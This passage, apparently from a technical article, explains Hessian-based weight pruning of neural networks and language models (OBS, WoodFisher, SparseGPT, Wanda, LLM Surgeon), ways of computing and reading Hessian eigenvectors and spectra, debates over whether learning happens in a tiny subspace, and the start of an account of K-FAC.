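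These results show that trained networks had many weights that could be removed. They are weaker evidence that OBS chooses weights better than other rules, because the MONK's and NETtalk results include no networks pruned by size or by OBD. The evidence for that claim comes from XOR, where a network with nine weights can tolerate few wrong deletions.

Hassibi and Stork also claim that the pruned MONK 1 network is simple enough for researchers to recover the logical rules that generated the data, using a separate rule-extraction method. They suggest that OBS may therefore help with the complaint that neural networks are unintelligible. The claim is plausible for a network with 14 weights and a task built from logical rules, but the paper doesn't print any recovered rules. Researchers also knew the short rules for this task beforehand, and they have no such rules to check against for most of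 what a language model does.

A deeper difficulty is that the pruned network is a different network. In the three-weight example, w₁ and w₂ contributed equally in the original. After OBS, w₂ contributes nearly everything the two did together, and w₁ would if we had broken the tie the other way. Someone who studies the pruned network learns one way to do the task, which may not be how the original did it. To draw conclusions about the original, they would have to ablate its own weights.

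### From thousands of weights to billions

For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million weights, the inverse Hessian would have about 650 trillion entries. Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, made the calculation feasible by running the same kind of recursion on the gradients of each example's loss, which gives the inverse of the empirical Fisher. They also kept only blocks along the matrix's diagonal, ignoring interactions between weights in different blocks. For ResNet-50, each block covered 1,000 weights. A few hundred gradients were usually enough, though in the larger experiments each gradient was averaged over a small batch of images.

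Kunstner and colleagues warned against using the empirical Fisher, partly because it can vanish as a network fits its data. Singh and Alistarh reply that the individual gradients did not vanish in their trained networks. In small networks, the empirical Fisher looked much like the Hessian apart from its overall scale, which does not affect a ranking. Their evidence for this resemblance is largely visual, so the pruning results are stronger evidence for using the empirical Fisher.

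The WoodFisher paper also tested pruning in one step, without retraining, on ResNet-20, a smaller image classifier with about 300,000 weights. Once more than 30% of the weights were removed, ranking them by the diagonal of the Fisher gave lower accuracy than ranking them by size, even with 16,000 samples. WoodFisher needed only 1,000 samples, and its accuracy was about 5 points above the best size-based method at 70% removal and 10 points above it at 80%. Its results improved steadily with larger blocks, which capture more of the interactions between weights. The second-order scores therefore worked much better when they included these interactions, which OBD leaves out.

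Retraining narrows the gap between ranking weights by curvature and ranking them by size alone. Singh and Alistarh pruned ResNet-50 gradually, retraining along the way. At 80% removal, accuracy was 76.76% with WoodFisher and 76.59% with size alone, against 77.01% for the full network. At 98% removal, the figures were 65.55% and 64.28%. Better curvature information still helped, but retraining had evidently repaired most of the damage from pruning by size. Hassibi and Stork had called it wishful thinking to expect training to repair many wrong deletions.

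Retraining a large language model is expensive, so Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, changed the loss instead. They prune each layer so that its outputs stay close to the original ones, minimising

‖WX − W′X‖²

where W is the layer's original weight matrix, W′ the pruned one and X the layer's inputs on some sample text. This loss is exactly quadratic, and it is zero at the original weights. Two of OBD's assumptions therefore hold exactly, and the OBS formula gives the true cost of a deletion, as measured by this layer's output. The Hessian is proportional to XXᵀ and is the same for every row of W, each of which holds the weights into one output neuron.

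Rows that lose different weights can no longer share an inverse. SparseGPT avoids this problem by working through the columns from left to right and adjusting only weights further to the right to compensate for each removal. Every row can then use the same sequence of inverses, whichever weights it has lost, but fewer weights are available for each correction. Frantar and Alistarh used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, in about four hours on one graphics processor. The model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, was 8.35 before pruning and 8.21 after. Removing the smallest half of the weights instead raised it to about 43,000.

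Wanda, a simpler and widely used method, scores each weight by |w_ij| × ‖X_j‖, its size times the overall strength of the input it multiplies. Apart from a constant, this is the square root of the OBD saliency for SparseGPT's loss, so it ranks weights in the same order. For this loss, the factor multiplying x_j² in Le Cun's formula is constant. Wanda doesn't correct the remaining weights after removing others. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) compares the methods using the average squared error in a layer's output, tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ). Here ΔW is the change to the layer's weights, Σ is the matrix of average products between its inputs, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. Pruning by size replaces Σ with the identity matrix, Wanda keeps only its diagonal, and SparseGPT uses all of it.

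### Returning to the model's own loss

A small error in one layer's output may matter a great deal to the final prediction, or not at all. van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The LLM Surgeon*, therefore went back to the loss of the whole model. They approximate each layer's empirical Fisher with K-FAC, which builds it from a small matrix for the layer's inputs and another for its output gradients. They also handle the joint deletion that single saliencies get wrong. For a set K of weights, the OBS cost becomes

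½ w_Kᵀ ([H⁻¹]_KK)⁻¹ w_K

with the Fisher approximation in place of H. Applied to w₁ and w₂ in the three-weight example, the formula gives the correct 3.9. Searching over all possible sets is hopeless, so the method still chooses weights by their separate scores and uses the joint formula only to correct those that remain. It prunes in several rounds and measures the curvature again after each, because the quadratic approximation holds only near the current weights.

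The table gives their WikiText-2 perplexities (lower is better) for two language models with about seven billion weights each. Before pruning, OPT-6.7B scores 10.86 and Llama 2 7B scores 5.12.

| Method | OPT-6.7B, 20% removed | OPT-6.7B, 30% removed | Llama 2 7B, 20% removed | Llama 2 7B, 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 11.26 | 12.22 | 5.37 | 6.03 |
| Diagonal, from inputs only | 39.85 | 810 | 116 | 6,549 |
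| Diagonal, from inputs and gradients | 39,928 | 19,506 | 5.19 | 5.60 |
| SparseGPT | 10.86 | 10.89 | 5.58 | 5.71 |
| LLM Surgeon | 10.87 | 10.82 | 5.20 | 5.36 |

A curvature score can perform far worse than a score that ignores curvature. The second row is especially surprising because its score is essentially Wanda's, and Wanda works well on Llama 2 7B even at 50% removal. The likely cause is how the weights are ranked. Wanda compares each weight only with others feeding the same neuron, whereas the LLM Surgeon ranks weights from all layers together. If the diagonal baseline did the same, it compared errors in different layers' outputs as though they were in the same units, and it could have removed nearly all the weights in some layers.

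The LLM Surgeon's lead over SparseGPT is harder to judge. At 50% removal on Llama 2 7B, van der Ouderaa and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.08 for their method and 6.51 for SparseGPT. But Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, got 6.09 from SparseGPT on the same model at the same removal level, using longer samples of text to estimate the Hessian. On OPT-1.3B, van der Ouderaa and colleagues report a perplexity of 26.77 for SparseGPT, while Frantar and Alistarh had reported 17.46. Differences in set-up may explain much of the lead.

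The case for using more of the curvature is stronger when whole rows and columns are removed. When van der Ouderaa and colleagues removed 20% of Llama 2 7B this way, perplexity was 347,960 if they chose what to remove by size alone, 9.14 with the diagonal K-FAC score and 6.18 with the full method. Deleting a row removes thousands of weights that act together, so adding up their separate saliencies fails.

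### Second-order and simpler scores in 2026

Kong and colleagues compared pruning by weight size, Wanda and SparseGPT on models with up to 405 billion weights, without retraining. These are some of their WikiText-2 perplexities.

| Model | Unpruned | Removed | Size alone | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 | 50% | 14.89 | 6.31 | 6.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 | 65% | about 37,000 | 18.81 | 10.64 |
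| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.84 | 50% | 150.9 | 8.76 | 7.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.84 | 65% | about 34,000 | 36.48 | 14.51 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.34 | 50% | 40.27 | 2.75 | 2.59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.34 | 65% | about 11,000 | 5.64 | 4.86 |

At 50% sparsity, most of the benefit comes from taking the inputs into account, which Wanda does without inverting a matrix. Using the full Hessian, as SparseGPT does, adds a modest improvement, but it sometimes adds nothing on six question-answering benchmarks, where Llama 2 13B averaged 52.87 with Wanda and 52.84 with SparseGPT. The full Hessian matters much more at 65% sparsity.

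We can't tell from this comparison how much better SparseGPT ranks weights, because it also corrects the ones it keeps. Wisp+, one of the new methods from Kong and colleagues, helps separate the two effects because it makes no corrections. In two of the matrices in each transformer layer, it replaces Wanda's input strengths with a measure of how inputs differ when a neuron responds to them very differently. At 65% removal on Llama 2 7B, its perplexity was 13.17, which closes about two thirds of the gap between Wanda and SparseGPT. Evidently, a better way of scoring weights can achieve much of SparseGPT's improvement over Wanda without any corrections.

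Second-order methods are also still improving. ALPS, which solves the layer-wise problem more thoroughly than SparseGPT, reached a perplexity of 8.24 in the same setting. Kong and colleagues then changed its Hessian to mainly protect differences between outputs, which lowered perplexity to 7.94. Because the solver stayed the same, this second gain came from changing the definition of what to preserve.

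All these figures come from models that were pruned using WikiText-2 training text and then tested on WikiText-2. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, show how much damage this choice of sample can hide. They removed 60% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the share of its original benchmark scores that it kept, averaged over general knowledge, common sense, code and mathematics. "Web text" below means C4, a common default for such samples, and the mixture drew equally on all four kinds of text.

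| Method | Sample text | General | Code | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | none | 14.5% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| Wanda | web text | 41.7% | 1.3% | 34.0% |
| Wanda | mixture | 40.9% | 14.7% | 37.8% |
| SparseGPT | web text | 60.7% | 0.4% | 40.0% |
| SparseGPT | mixture | 59.7% | 52.3% | 58.8% |

When calibrated on web text, SparseGPT kept most of the model's general ability but destroyed its ability to write code, and did slightly worse than Wanda on code. A more exact Hessian can't make up for calibration data that leaves out a behaviour. When both methods were calibrated on the mixture, SparseGPT's average lead over Wanda grew from 6 points to 21.

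A smaller error in a layer's output doesn't guarantee a better model either. Queries and keys are two sets of activations in an attention head that affect its output through their products, yet Wanda scores their weight matrices separately. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *QK-Wanda*, scored each matrix with information from the other and pruned only these matrices in 15 models. The error in the reconstructed products was on average 60% lower than Wanda's at 50% removal and 45% lower at 80%. The effect on the finished models varied, with a large gain of 5.94 points in average benchmark accuracy for Llama 2 70B at 80% removal. Ilin and Richtárik take the uneven results as a sign that local error is a limited predictor of a model's quality.

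Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model's internal features survive pruning, which matters to researchers who want to understand the model as well as shrink it. Gupte and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into features that people can often label. They checked whether autoencoders trained on the full models still worked after pruning, without training new ones. Wanda and SparseGPT preserved the features substantially better than pruning by weight size did, and the middle layers were the most easily damaged under every method. Kong and colleagues, however, looked at neurons that give very different outputs for similar inputs. A version of their method that needs less computation improved perplexity over Wanda but preserved this behaviour hardly any better.

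## Computing and reading the eigenvectors of the Hessian

The eigenvectors of the Hessian show which combinations of weights the loss curves sharply or gently along, which scores for single weights miss. Textbook methods for finding eigenvectors need the whole matrix, which is too large to store for most networks, so researchers use methods that need only the product of the Hessian and a vector.

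### Multiplying by a matrix that is too large to store

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. To compute it, we take the slope of the loss along v, which is the single number gᵀv, and differentiate that number with respect to the weights while holding v fixed:

∇(gᵀv) = Hv

The software that computes gradients can also multiply the Hessian by a vector directly. This takes about as much work as computing a few gradients, and the result is a vector with one entry per weight.

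Another way is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and subtract:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) uses this version because it needs only two ordinary gradient passes, which existing software can run on models split across many processors. If the step ε is too large, higher derivatives distort the answer, and if it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors dominate their difference. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a few large eigenvalues stood out clearly when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the eigenvalues looked like those of a random matrix.

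### Power iteration and the Lanczos method

The simplest way to find the top eigenvector is power iteration, which multiplies a vector by H again and again. With the two-weight Hessian from earlier (5 on the diagonal, 4 off it), a start at (1, 0) gives

(1, 0) → (5, 4) → (41, 40) → (365, 364)

Each multiplication stretches the steep part of the vector by a factor of 9 and leaves the shallow part unchanged, so the vector soon points almost exactly along (1, 1). To find the next eigenvector, we repeat the process while removing any component along the one we already found.

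Power iteration is slow when eigenvalues are close together. If the top two are 1 and 0.99, it takes about 460 multiplications to shrink the component along the second eigenvector a hundredfold relative to the component along the first. Power iteration also finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative.

The Lanczos method makes better use of the same products because it combines all the vectors it has produced instead of keeping only the last. It starts from a unit vector q₁ and repeats one step:

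βₖ₊₁ qₖ₊₁ = Hqₖ − αₖqₖ − βₖqₖ₋₁, where αₖ = qₖᵀHqₖ

At each step, we multiply the latest vector by H, subtract the parts along the last two vectors, and scale what remains to length one. After m steps, the α's form the diagonal of a small m × m matrix T, and the β's are the entries next to it. The eigenvalues of T, known as Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of H, and the largest and smallest converge first. To approximate an eigenvector of H, we add up the q's, weighted by the entries of an eigenvector of T. The result is called a Ritz vector.

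In exact arithmetic, every new q is at right angles to all the earlier ones. Rounding errors gradually destroy these right angles, and the method then produces spurious copies of eigenvalues it has already found, called ghost eigenvalues. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, found that the basic recurrence lost accuracy after about 100 steps whatever numerical precision they used. They ran 1,200 steps on a language model with 168 million weights by storing every q and repeatedly removing the overlaps between them. The stored vectors for one run filled about 750 gigabytes across 16 graphics processors.

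### Estimating the spectrum

The spectrum is the full list of a matrix's eigenvalues. There are 168 million of them for that model, too many to compute, but stochastic Lanczos quadrature can estimate how many lie in each range.

The method starts Lanczos from a random unit vector, whose squared component along each of the p eigenvectors of H is 1/p on average. Each Ritz value has a weight, which is the squared first entry of the matching eigenvector of T. Multiplying this weight by p estimates how many eigenvalues of H the Ritz value represents. In the two-weight network, two steps starting from (1, 0) give Ritz values of 9 and 1, each with a weight of one half. Multiplying by p = 2 correctly gives one eigenvalue at 9 and one at 1.

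In a large network, most Ritz values each represent a huge group of eigenvalues, and the corresponding Ritz vector is a mixture of that group's eigenvectors. The mixture can show which layers those eigenvectors involve, but we can't ablate it as if it were a single eigenvector.

The number of steps limits how small an eigenvalue the estimate can resolve. Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. With 10 steps the limit is a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue, and with 1,200 steps it is less than a millionth.

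### Sketching, and the largest networks so far

Sketched methods multiply H by many random vectors at once. Because H stretches high-curvature directions most, the products lean towards the top eigenvectors, and enough of them span nearly the same space as those eigenvectors. These methods then turn the products into perpendicular vectors Q, estimate the small matrix QᵀHQ, and find its eigenvectors. The random vectors are independent, so many processors can work on them in parallel, whereas each Lanczos step needs the result of the previous one.

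In *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) used such a method to compute more than 1,000 Hessian eigenvectors for networks with over 10 million weights. Memory is the main limit. They estimate that 1,000 eigenvectors take roughly 50 gigabytes for a network with 13 million weights. At the same precision, 1,000 eigenvectors would take 28 terabytes for a language model with seven billion weights. The sketch is also less accurate for the last eigenvectors it returns than for those with the steepest curvature.

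For much larger models, researchers have estimated only a rough outline of the spectrum. Granziol and Juarev used about ten Lanczos steps for their largest models, as did *HessFormer* (2025).

| Work | Network | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | ResNet-18, an image classifier | 11.7 million | Up to 1,500 eigenvectors |
| Meterez and colleagues | Language model | 168 million | Spectrum from 1,200 Lanczos steps |
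| *HessFormer* | DeepSeek language model | 70 billion | Spectrum from about 10 steps |
| Granziol and Juarev | OpenAI open-weight language model | 120 billion | Spectrum from 10 steps |

Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in the Hessian of a model with 120 billion weights. They took these as a sign that the model had not memorised the text, since directions of steep descent remained. They call this result indicative. They used pieces of text only 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and they don't know what the model was trained on.

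Computing time is also a limit. Meterez and colleagues averaged each product over 10 million tokens, so computing 1,200 products required passing 12 billion tokens through the model, four times as many as it was trained on. A sample ten times larger did not significantly change the spectrum.

Treating each layer separately would take much less computation, but it ignores the Hessian's entries that link different layers. Granziol and Juarev tested whether those entries can be ignored on Qwen-0.6B, which has 28 layers. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector and compared one layer's part of the result with what that layer's own entries contributed. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged 0.31. It would be about 0.19 if all the Hessian's entries were about equally large, so a layer's own entries are larger than average,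 but the entries linking it to the other 27 layers together contribute more to the result.

They also report a cosine of almost zero and a relative error of 1.21 for a coding model, which are hard to reconcile. Ignoring a layer's own contribution would give an error of 1, and a contribution large enough to raise the error above 1 should, on average, align with the full product that contains it. Numerical error seems a more likely explanation than unusually strong links between layers.

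### Why classifiers have about as many outliers as classes

The Hessian spectrum of a trained classifier usually has a few large eigenvalues, called the outliers, and many near zero, called the bulk. Fernandez and colleagues credit Sagun, Papyan and others with establishing this pattern. Meterez and colleagues report that Papyan and Ghorbani found roughly as many outliers as classes in image classifiers.

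The last layer of a small network shows how such a number can arise. Suppose 100 neurons feed one output, and each neuron independently outputs 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest. With a loss of half the squared error, each entry of the Hessian for the 100 weights is the average product of the corresponding neurons' outputs, as in the two-weight network. The diagonal entries are 0.5 and the others are 0.25.

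The loss has a curvature of 25.25 along the direction that raises all 100 weights equally, and 0.25 in every direction at right angles to it. The difference arises because the neurons' outputs are never negative. Raising all the weights therefore increases the output on nearly every input, while the effects of raising some and lowering others largely cancel. With ten outputs, there are ten steep directions, one per output, and 990 shallow ones.

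The same argument applies to the whole network. If m is the average gradient of one output with respect to all the weights, the Gauss–Newton matrix for squared error contains a term mmᵀ for that output, plus a term for how the gradient varies around its average. A network with C outputs therefore has up to C directions in which the effects on different inputs add up. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) explain the largest eigenvalues of their networks this way in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*. Their networks use ReLU neurons, which have a positive average output because they output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a softmax at the end, raising all the logits equally doesn't change the network's output, so C − 1 outliers remain.

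Moving the weights along one of these top eigenvectors mostly makes the network favour some answers over others across a wide range of inputs. This change is often damaging, but it does little to explain how the network recognises anything.

Language models have a similar pattern on a larger scale, because their "classes" are the tokens they can predict. Meterez and colleagues studied a model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and the steep part of its spectrum often ended at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The eigenvectors for this steep part lay largely in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's final activations into a score for each token.

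Beyond this point the eigenvalues fell gradually, with no clear gap, and the eigenvectors were spread across layer types roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each. For the Gauss–Newton matrix, the i-th eigenvalue fell roughly as 1/i^0.96. At that rate, the directions ranked from 100,000 to a million have about as much total curvature as those from a million to ten million, so any cut-off between important and unimportant directions would be arbitrary.

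Some of these results are for the Hessian after rescaling by Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. This rescaling changes the eigenvectors. When Meterez and colleagues trained with batches of 1,024 sequences, the group of steep directions in the unembedding layer disappeared from the rescaled matrix. Extreme positive and negative eigenvalues appeared instead, with eigenvectors almost entirely in one type of layer. The researchers suspect the cause is neurons that are almost never active. Adam divides by the typical size of a weight's past gradients, which is close to zero for these neurons, so some of the steepest directions in the rescaled matrix may come from dividing by a tiny number.

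We can also plot how moving the weights along an eigenvector changes the network's output. Liu did this in *Depth 4* for small networks that learn a curve with one input and one output. The eigenvectors that produced the highest-frequency ripples had eigenvalues close to zero. So in these networks, moving along a shallow direction can still change the function, but in fine detail and by a small amount per unit of movement.

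### Does learning happen in a tiny subspace?

The top subspace is the set of all linear combinations of the top eigenvectors. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found that after a short period of training, the gradient lies mostly in a top subspace with as many dimensions as there are classes. This subspace then changes little over long stretches of training.

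They argued that learning may happen mostly in this subspace. A small step of size η against the gradient g lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so if nearly all of g is in the top subspace, a step using only that part should lower the loss nearly as much. This assumes the slope stays roughly constant over the step.

Later experiments contradict the conclusion. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) restricted training to the top subspace and found that learning stalled, according to the summary by Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports the same result. Its experiments began with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on small batches of data. The loss stopped falling when training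 switched to updates in the top subspace. Updates with the top-subspace component removed lowered the loss just as ordinary SGD did.

An experiment in *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two parts of each update separately after 4,000 steps. Scaling the top part had little effect on the speed of learning, but scaling the rest had a marked effect. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same division when several copies of a network train separately and periodically combine their updates. Restricting the combined updates to the top subspace made the loss stall or diverge, but training without that part went about as well as usual.

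An example with two weights shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + b²), starting at a = 0.1 and b = 1. The gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along the steep direction a. With a step size of 0.02, each update multiplies a by 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1 and b by 0.98. The weight a therefore alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, while b shrinks steadily towards zero.

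| Updates allowed | Loss at the start | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Steep weight only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shallow weight only | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Gur-Ari and colleagues' formula predicts that the first step lowers the loss by 0.02 × 101 = 2.02, which is more than the loss itself. The actual drop is 0.02, because the slope along the steep direction reverses before the step is over.

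Real training often runs near this limit. Meterez and colleagues cite earlier work in which the largest eigenvalue rose during large-batch training to about 2 divided by the step size, as in the example. Their own language model trained close to instability at all three batch sizes they tried, but with small and medium batches, noise from the choice of training examples caused this.

The gradient is therefore a poor guide to where there is still something to learn. On a quadratic loss, the amount by which movement along eigenvector uᵢ could still lower the loss is

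(uᵢᵀg)² / 2λᵢ

where λᵢ is the eigenvalue. In the example, this gives 10²/200 = 0.5 for the steep direction and 1²/2 = 0.5 for the shallow one. They have equal amounts left to gain, even though one has ten times the slope.

Meterez and colleagues estimated this quantity across the spectrum of their trained model, using the rescaled Gauss–Newton matrix. In the part of the tail they could resolve, it fell slowly, roughly as 1/i^0.1 to 1/i^0.2. With an exponent of 0.15, the direction ranked one millionth offers about 70% as much improvement as the one ranked 100,000th. There are also many more directions at the lower ranks, so the remaining improvement is spread over a very large number of shallow directions.

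The optimiser also affects how closely updates align with the top eigenvector and how much that eigenvector changes during training. When Marjankowska and colleagues trained small networks with Adam on handwritten digits, the gradient had an average cosine of about 0.26 with the top eigenvector, but Adam's update had a cosine of only about 0.05. The top eigenvector also kept rotating under Adam, and eventually differed from its earlier direction almost as much as the top eigenvectors of two unrelated, untrained networks differ from each other. It settled down much more under SGD. Individual eigenvectors can rotate or swap places even within a stable top subspace, so it is risky to attach a lasting meaning to a single one.

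*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) found that training restricted to "the bulk" made no progress unless the bulk subspace was very large. This doesn't conflict with the other results, because the bulk here belongs to a different matrix, which describes how the trained weights depend on the initial ones.

The top eigenvectors matter in the narrow sense that small changes along them raise the loss sharply, so an edit or a compression method should avoid disturbing them. But they are a poor guide to the directions in which a network learns. A search for the parts of a computation would probably miss most of those parts if it stopped after the first ten eigenvectors. The training experiments can't settle this, because they restrict how a network changes during training and don't remove anything from a finished network.

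### Why most directions are nearly flat

Kühn and Rosenow trace the bulk to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. The clearest case is a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, whose output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix M,

(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so M can change both layers without affecting the output. If the input and the hidden layer each have N neurons, M has N² entries, and each gives an independent flat direction. With N = 20 and three outputs, the network has 20² + 3 × 20 = 460 weights. The Hessian at the minimum has 400 eigenvalues of exactly zero and only 60 that aren't.

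Useful networks are nonlinear, which breaks most of these symmetries. To study the effect, Kühn and Rosenow introduced the nonlinearity gradually. Their neurons multiply negative inputs by 1 − ε and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the network is linear at ε = 0 and an ordinary ReLU network at ε = 1. They trained a student network to copy a teacher network and computed the Hessian where the two are identical and the loss is zero.

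All but twenty of the zero eigenvalues grew roughly as ε². At this minimum, the curvature along a direction is proportional to the average squared change in the output. Along a symmetry direction, the linear part of the network contributes no change, so any change comes from the nonlinearity and is proportional to ε, which makes the curvature proportional to ε². The other twenty eigenvalues stayed at zero throughout because multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number still leaves the output unchanged.

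Even at ε = 1, a small gap separated the bulk from 63 larger eigenvalues. These were the 60 from the linear network and three more, one per output, from the average gradients. Kühn and Rosenow measured the share of each eigenvector's squared length that lay in the linear network's 400 flat directions. This share was near 1 for the bulk and near zero for the 60 curved directions, compared with an expected 400/460, or 0.87, for a random vector.

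Kühn and Rosenow repeated the test on a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights, trained to recognise objects in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Its test accuracy was 53%, which is normal for such a simple design. Real images vary very little along many input directions, which also produces small eigenvalues. To control for this effect, they rescaled the 100 main directions of variation to equal size and left the others much smaller. With ten classes and a softmax, a linear network would then have 100 × 9 = 900 curved directions.

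The result matched the prediction well. Apart from nine outliers, the steepest 900 or so eigenvectors had almost no overlap with the predicted flat directions, whereas a random vector would have an overlap of 0.998. Further down the spectrum, the overlap rose to nearly 1. Only the first 5,000 eigenvectors could be computed, but these covered 95% of the 900-dimensional curved space. The other 405,880 eigenvectors account for the remaining 5%, so on average about 0.01% of each one's squared length can lie outside the flat directions.

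Most of these flat directions come from the architecture. A linear network of the same shape would have 383,232 symmetry directions regardless of the images, and weak variation in the inputs accounts for another 26,748. When Kühn and Rosenow kept the images' original variation, the transition was gradual, but the steepest eigenvectors still had much less overlap than a random vector would.

A test on a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of its input, gave a similar result. The symmetry is exact if the input wraps around at its edges. Ordinary edges break it, but the 11 shallowest eigenvectors still lay almost entirely in the 11 symmetry directions. Kühn and Rosenow expect their account to hold for the fully connected parts of transformers, but they did not test this.

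The account also helps with the tiny-subspace dispute. In the training experiments, "the bulk" means everything outside a handful of top eigenvectors. In the CIFAR-10 network, that would include about 900 moderately curved directions and about 410,000 nearly flat ones. Training that excludes the top eigenvectors could therefore lower the loss by moving along the moderately curved directions. Moving along exact symmetry directions can't lower the loss, because it doesn't change the function.

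The bulk directions can still affect what the network computes. In a ReLU network, small movements along most of them leave the output of the matching linear network unchanged but alter the effect of the nonlinearity, which lets a network do more than a linear one. The symmetry account explains why the curvature is low, but not how much of the computation would be lost if we removed those components of the weights.

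### Which weights the steepest directions use

If the top eigenvectors were concentrated on the largest weights, we could find steep directions with little computation by looking at weight sizes. Fernandez and colleagues tested this by comparing the k largest weights with the top k eigenvectors. Their overlap score is the average share of the eigenvectors' squared length that falls on those k weights. In a network with D weights, the score expected by chance is k/D.

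The overlap was above chance in all four networks, and in ResNet-18 it was more than 1,000 times chance for small k. It was still small in absolute terms. For k = 100, chance is about 0.0009%, so an overlap 1,000 times larger would put less than 1% of the eigenvectors' squared length on the 100 largest weights. The ResNet-18 was also far from fully trained, with an accuracy of 17%. Large weights tend to lie in steeper directions, but we can learn very little about the top eigenvectors from knowing which weights are largest.

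Marjankowska and colleagues instead measured how many weights an eigenvector is spread over, whatever the size of those weights, by summing the fourth powers of its entries. A unit vector spread equally over four weights has entries of ½, so the sum is 4 × 1/16 = ¼. In general, a sum of 1/n means the vector is spread over roughly n weights.

In networks with about 90,000 weights, trained to recognise digits or items of clothing, the top eigenvector reached about 0.1 under Adam, which corresponds to roughly ten weights. For SGD, the main text gives a value approaching 10⁻⁵, the minimum for a network this size, while the appendix gives about 10⁻⁴, so the eigenvector was spread over at least several thousand weights. The optimisers differed in this way at most batch sizes and step sizes, but not when each update used the whole dataset.

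The choice of optimiser may therefore affect how well single-weight scores work. Scoring weights one at a time has a good chance of finding the weights in a steep direction if there are only ten of them. When the direction is spread over thousands, each weight contributes only slightly, and its score is little help in predicting what happens when they all change together. Marjankowska and colleagues suggest that concentrated eigenvectors could guide pruning, but they did not test this by pruning any networks.

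## Building a coordinate system for a layer from Kronecker-factored curvature

Storing 1,000 Hessian eigenvectors of a seven-billion-weight language model would take terabytes, and they would cover only a tiny fraction of its weight directions. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) needs far less memory because it approximates each layer's Fisher matrix separately, using two small matrices that give a complete set of approximate eigenvectors for that layer. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) lists later uses, including pruning, merging models and tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

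### The gradient of one example

A layer with weight matrix W turns its input activations a into outputs s = Wa, before any nonlinearity. The weight W_ij multiplies a_j and adds the result to s_i. Raising the weight by a small amount ε therefore raises s_i by εa_j. If g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to s_i, the loss changes by εg_i a_j. The gradient for that weight is g_i a_j, and for the whole matrix it is

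∇_W ℓ = g aᵀ

This is an outer product, a table of every entry of g multiplied by every entry of a. For example, g = (2, −1) and a = (3, 1) give

```
g aᵀ = |  6   2 |
       | −3  −1 |
```

Every row is a multiple of a, so the matrix has rank one. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, one example's gradient has a million entries, but 2,000 numbers determine all of them.

In a language model, every token position contributes its own outer product. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) pooled the positions from about 20 million tokens, treating each one as a separate example.

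### From one huge matrix to two small ones

The layer's part of the Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. For W_ij and W_kl, it is the average product of their gradients:

F_(ij),(kl) = E[g_i a_j g_k a_l]

The layer with a million weights has a trillion such entries. K-FAC replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

E[g_i g_k a_j a_l] ≈ E[g_i g_k] E[a_j a_l]

The averages on the right are the entries of two matrices, G = E[ggᵀ] for the output gradients and A = E[aaᵀ] for the input activations. The approximation is then

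F ≈ G ⊗ A

where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which contains every entry of G multiplied by every entry of A. G and A have only two million entries between them.

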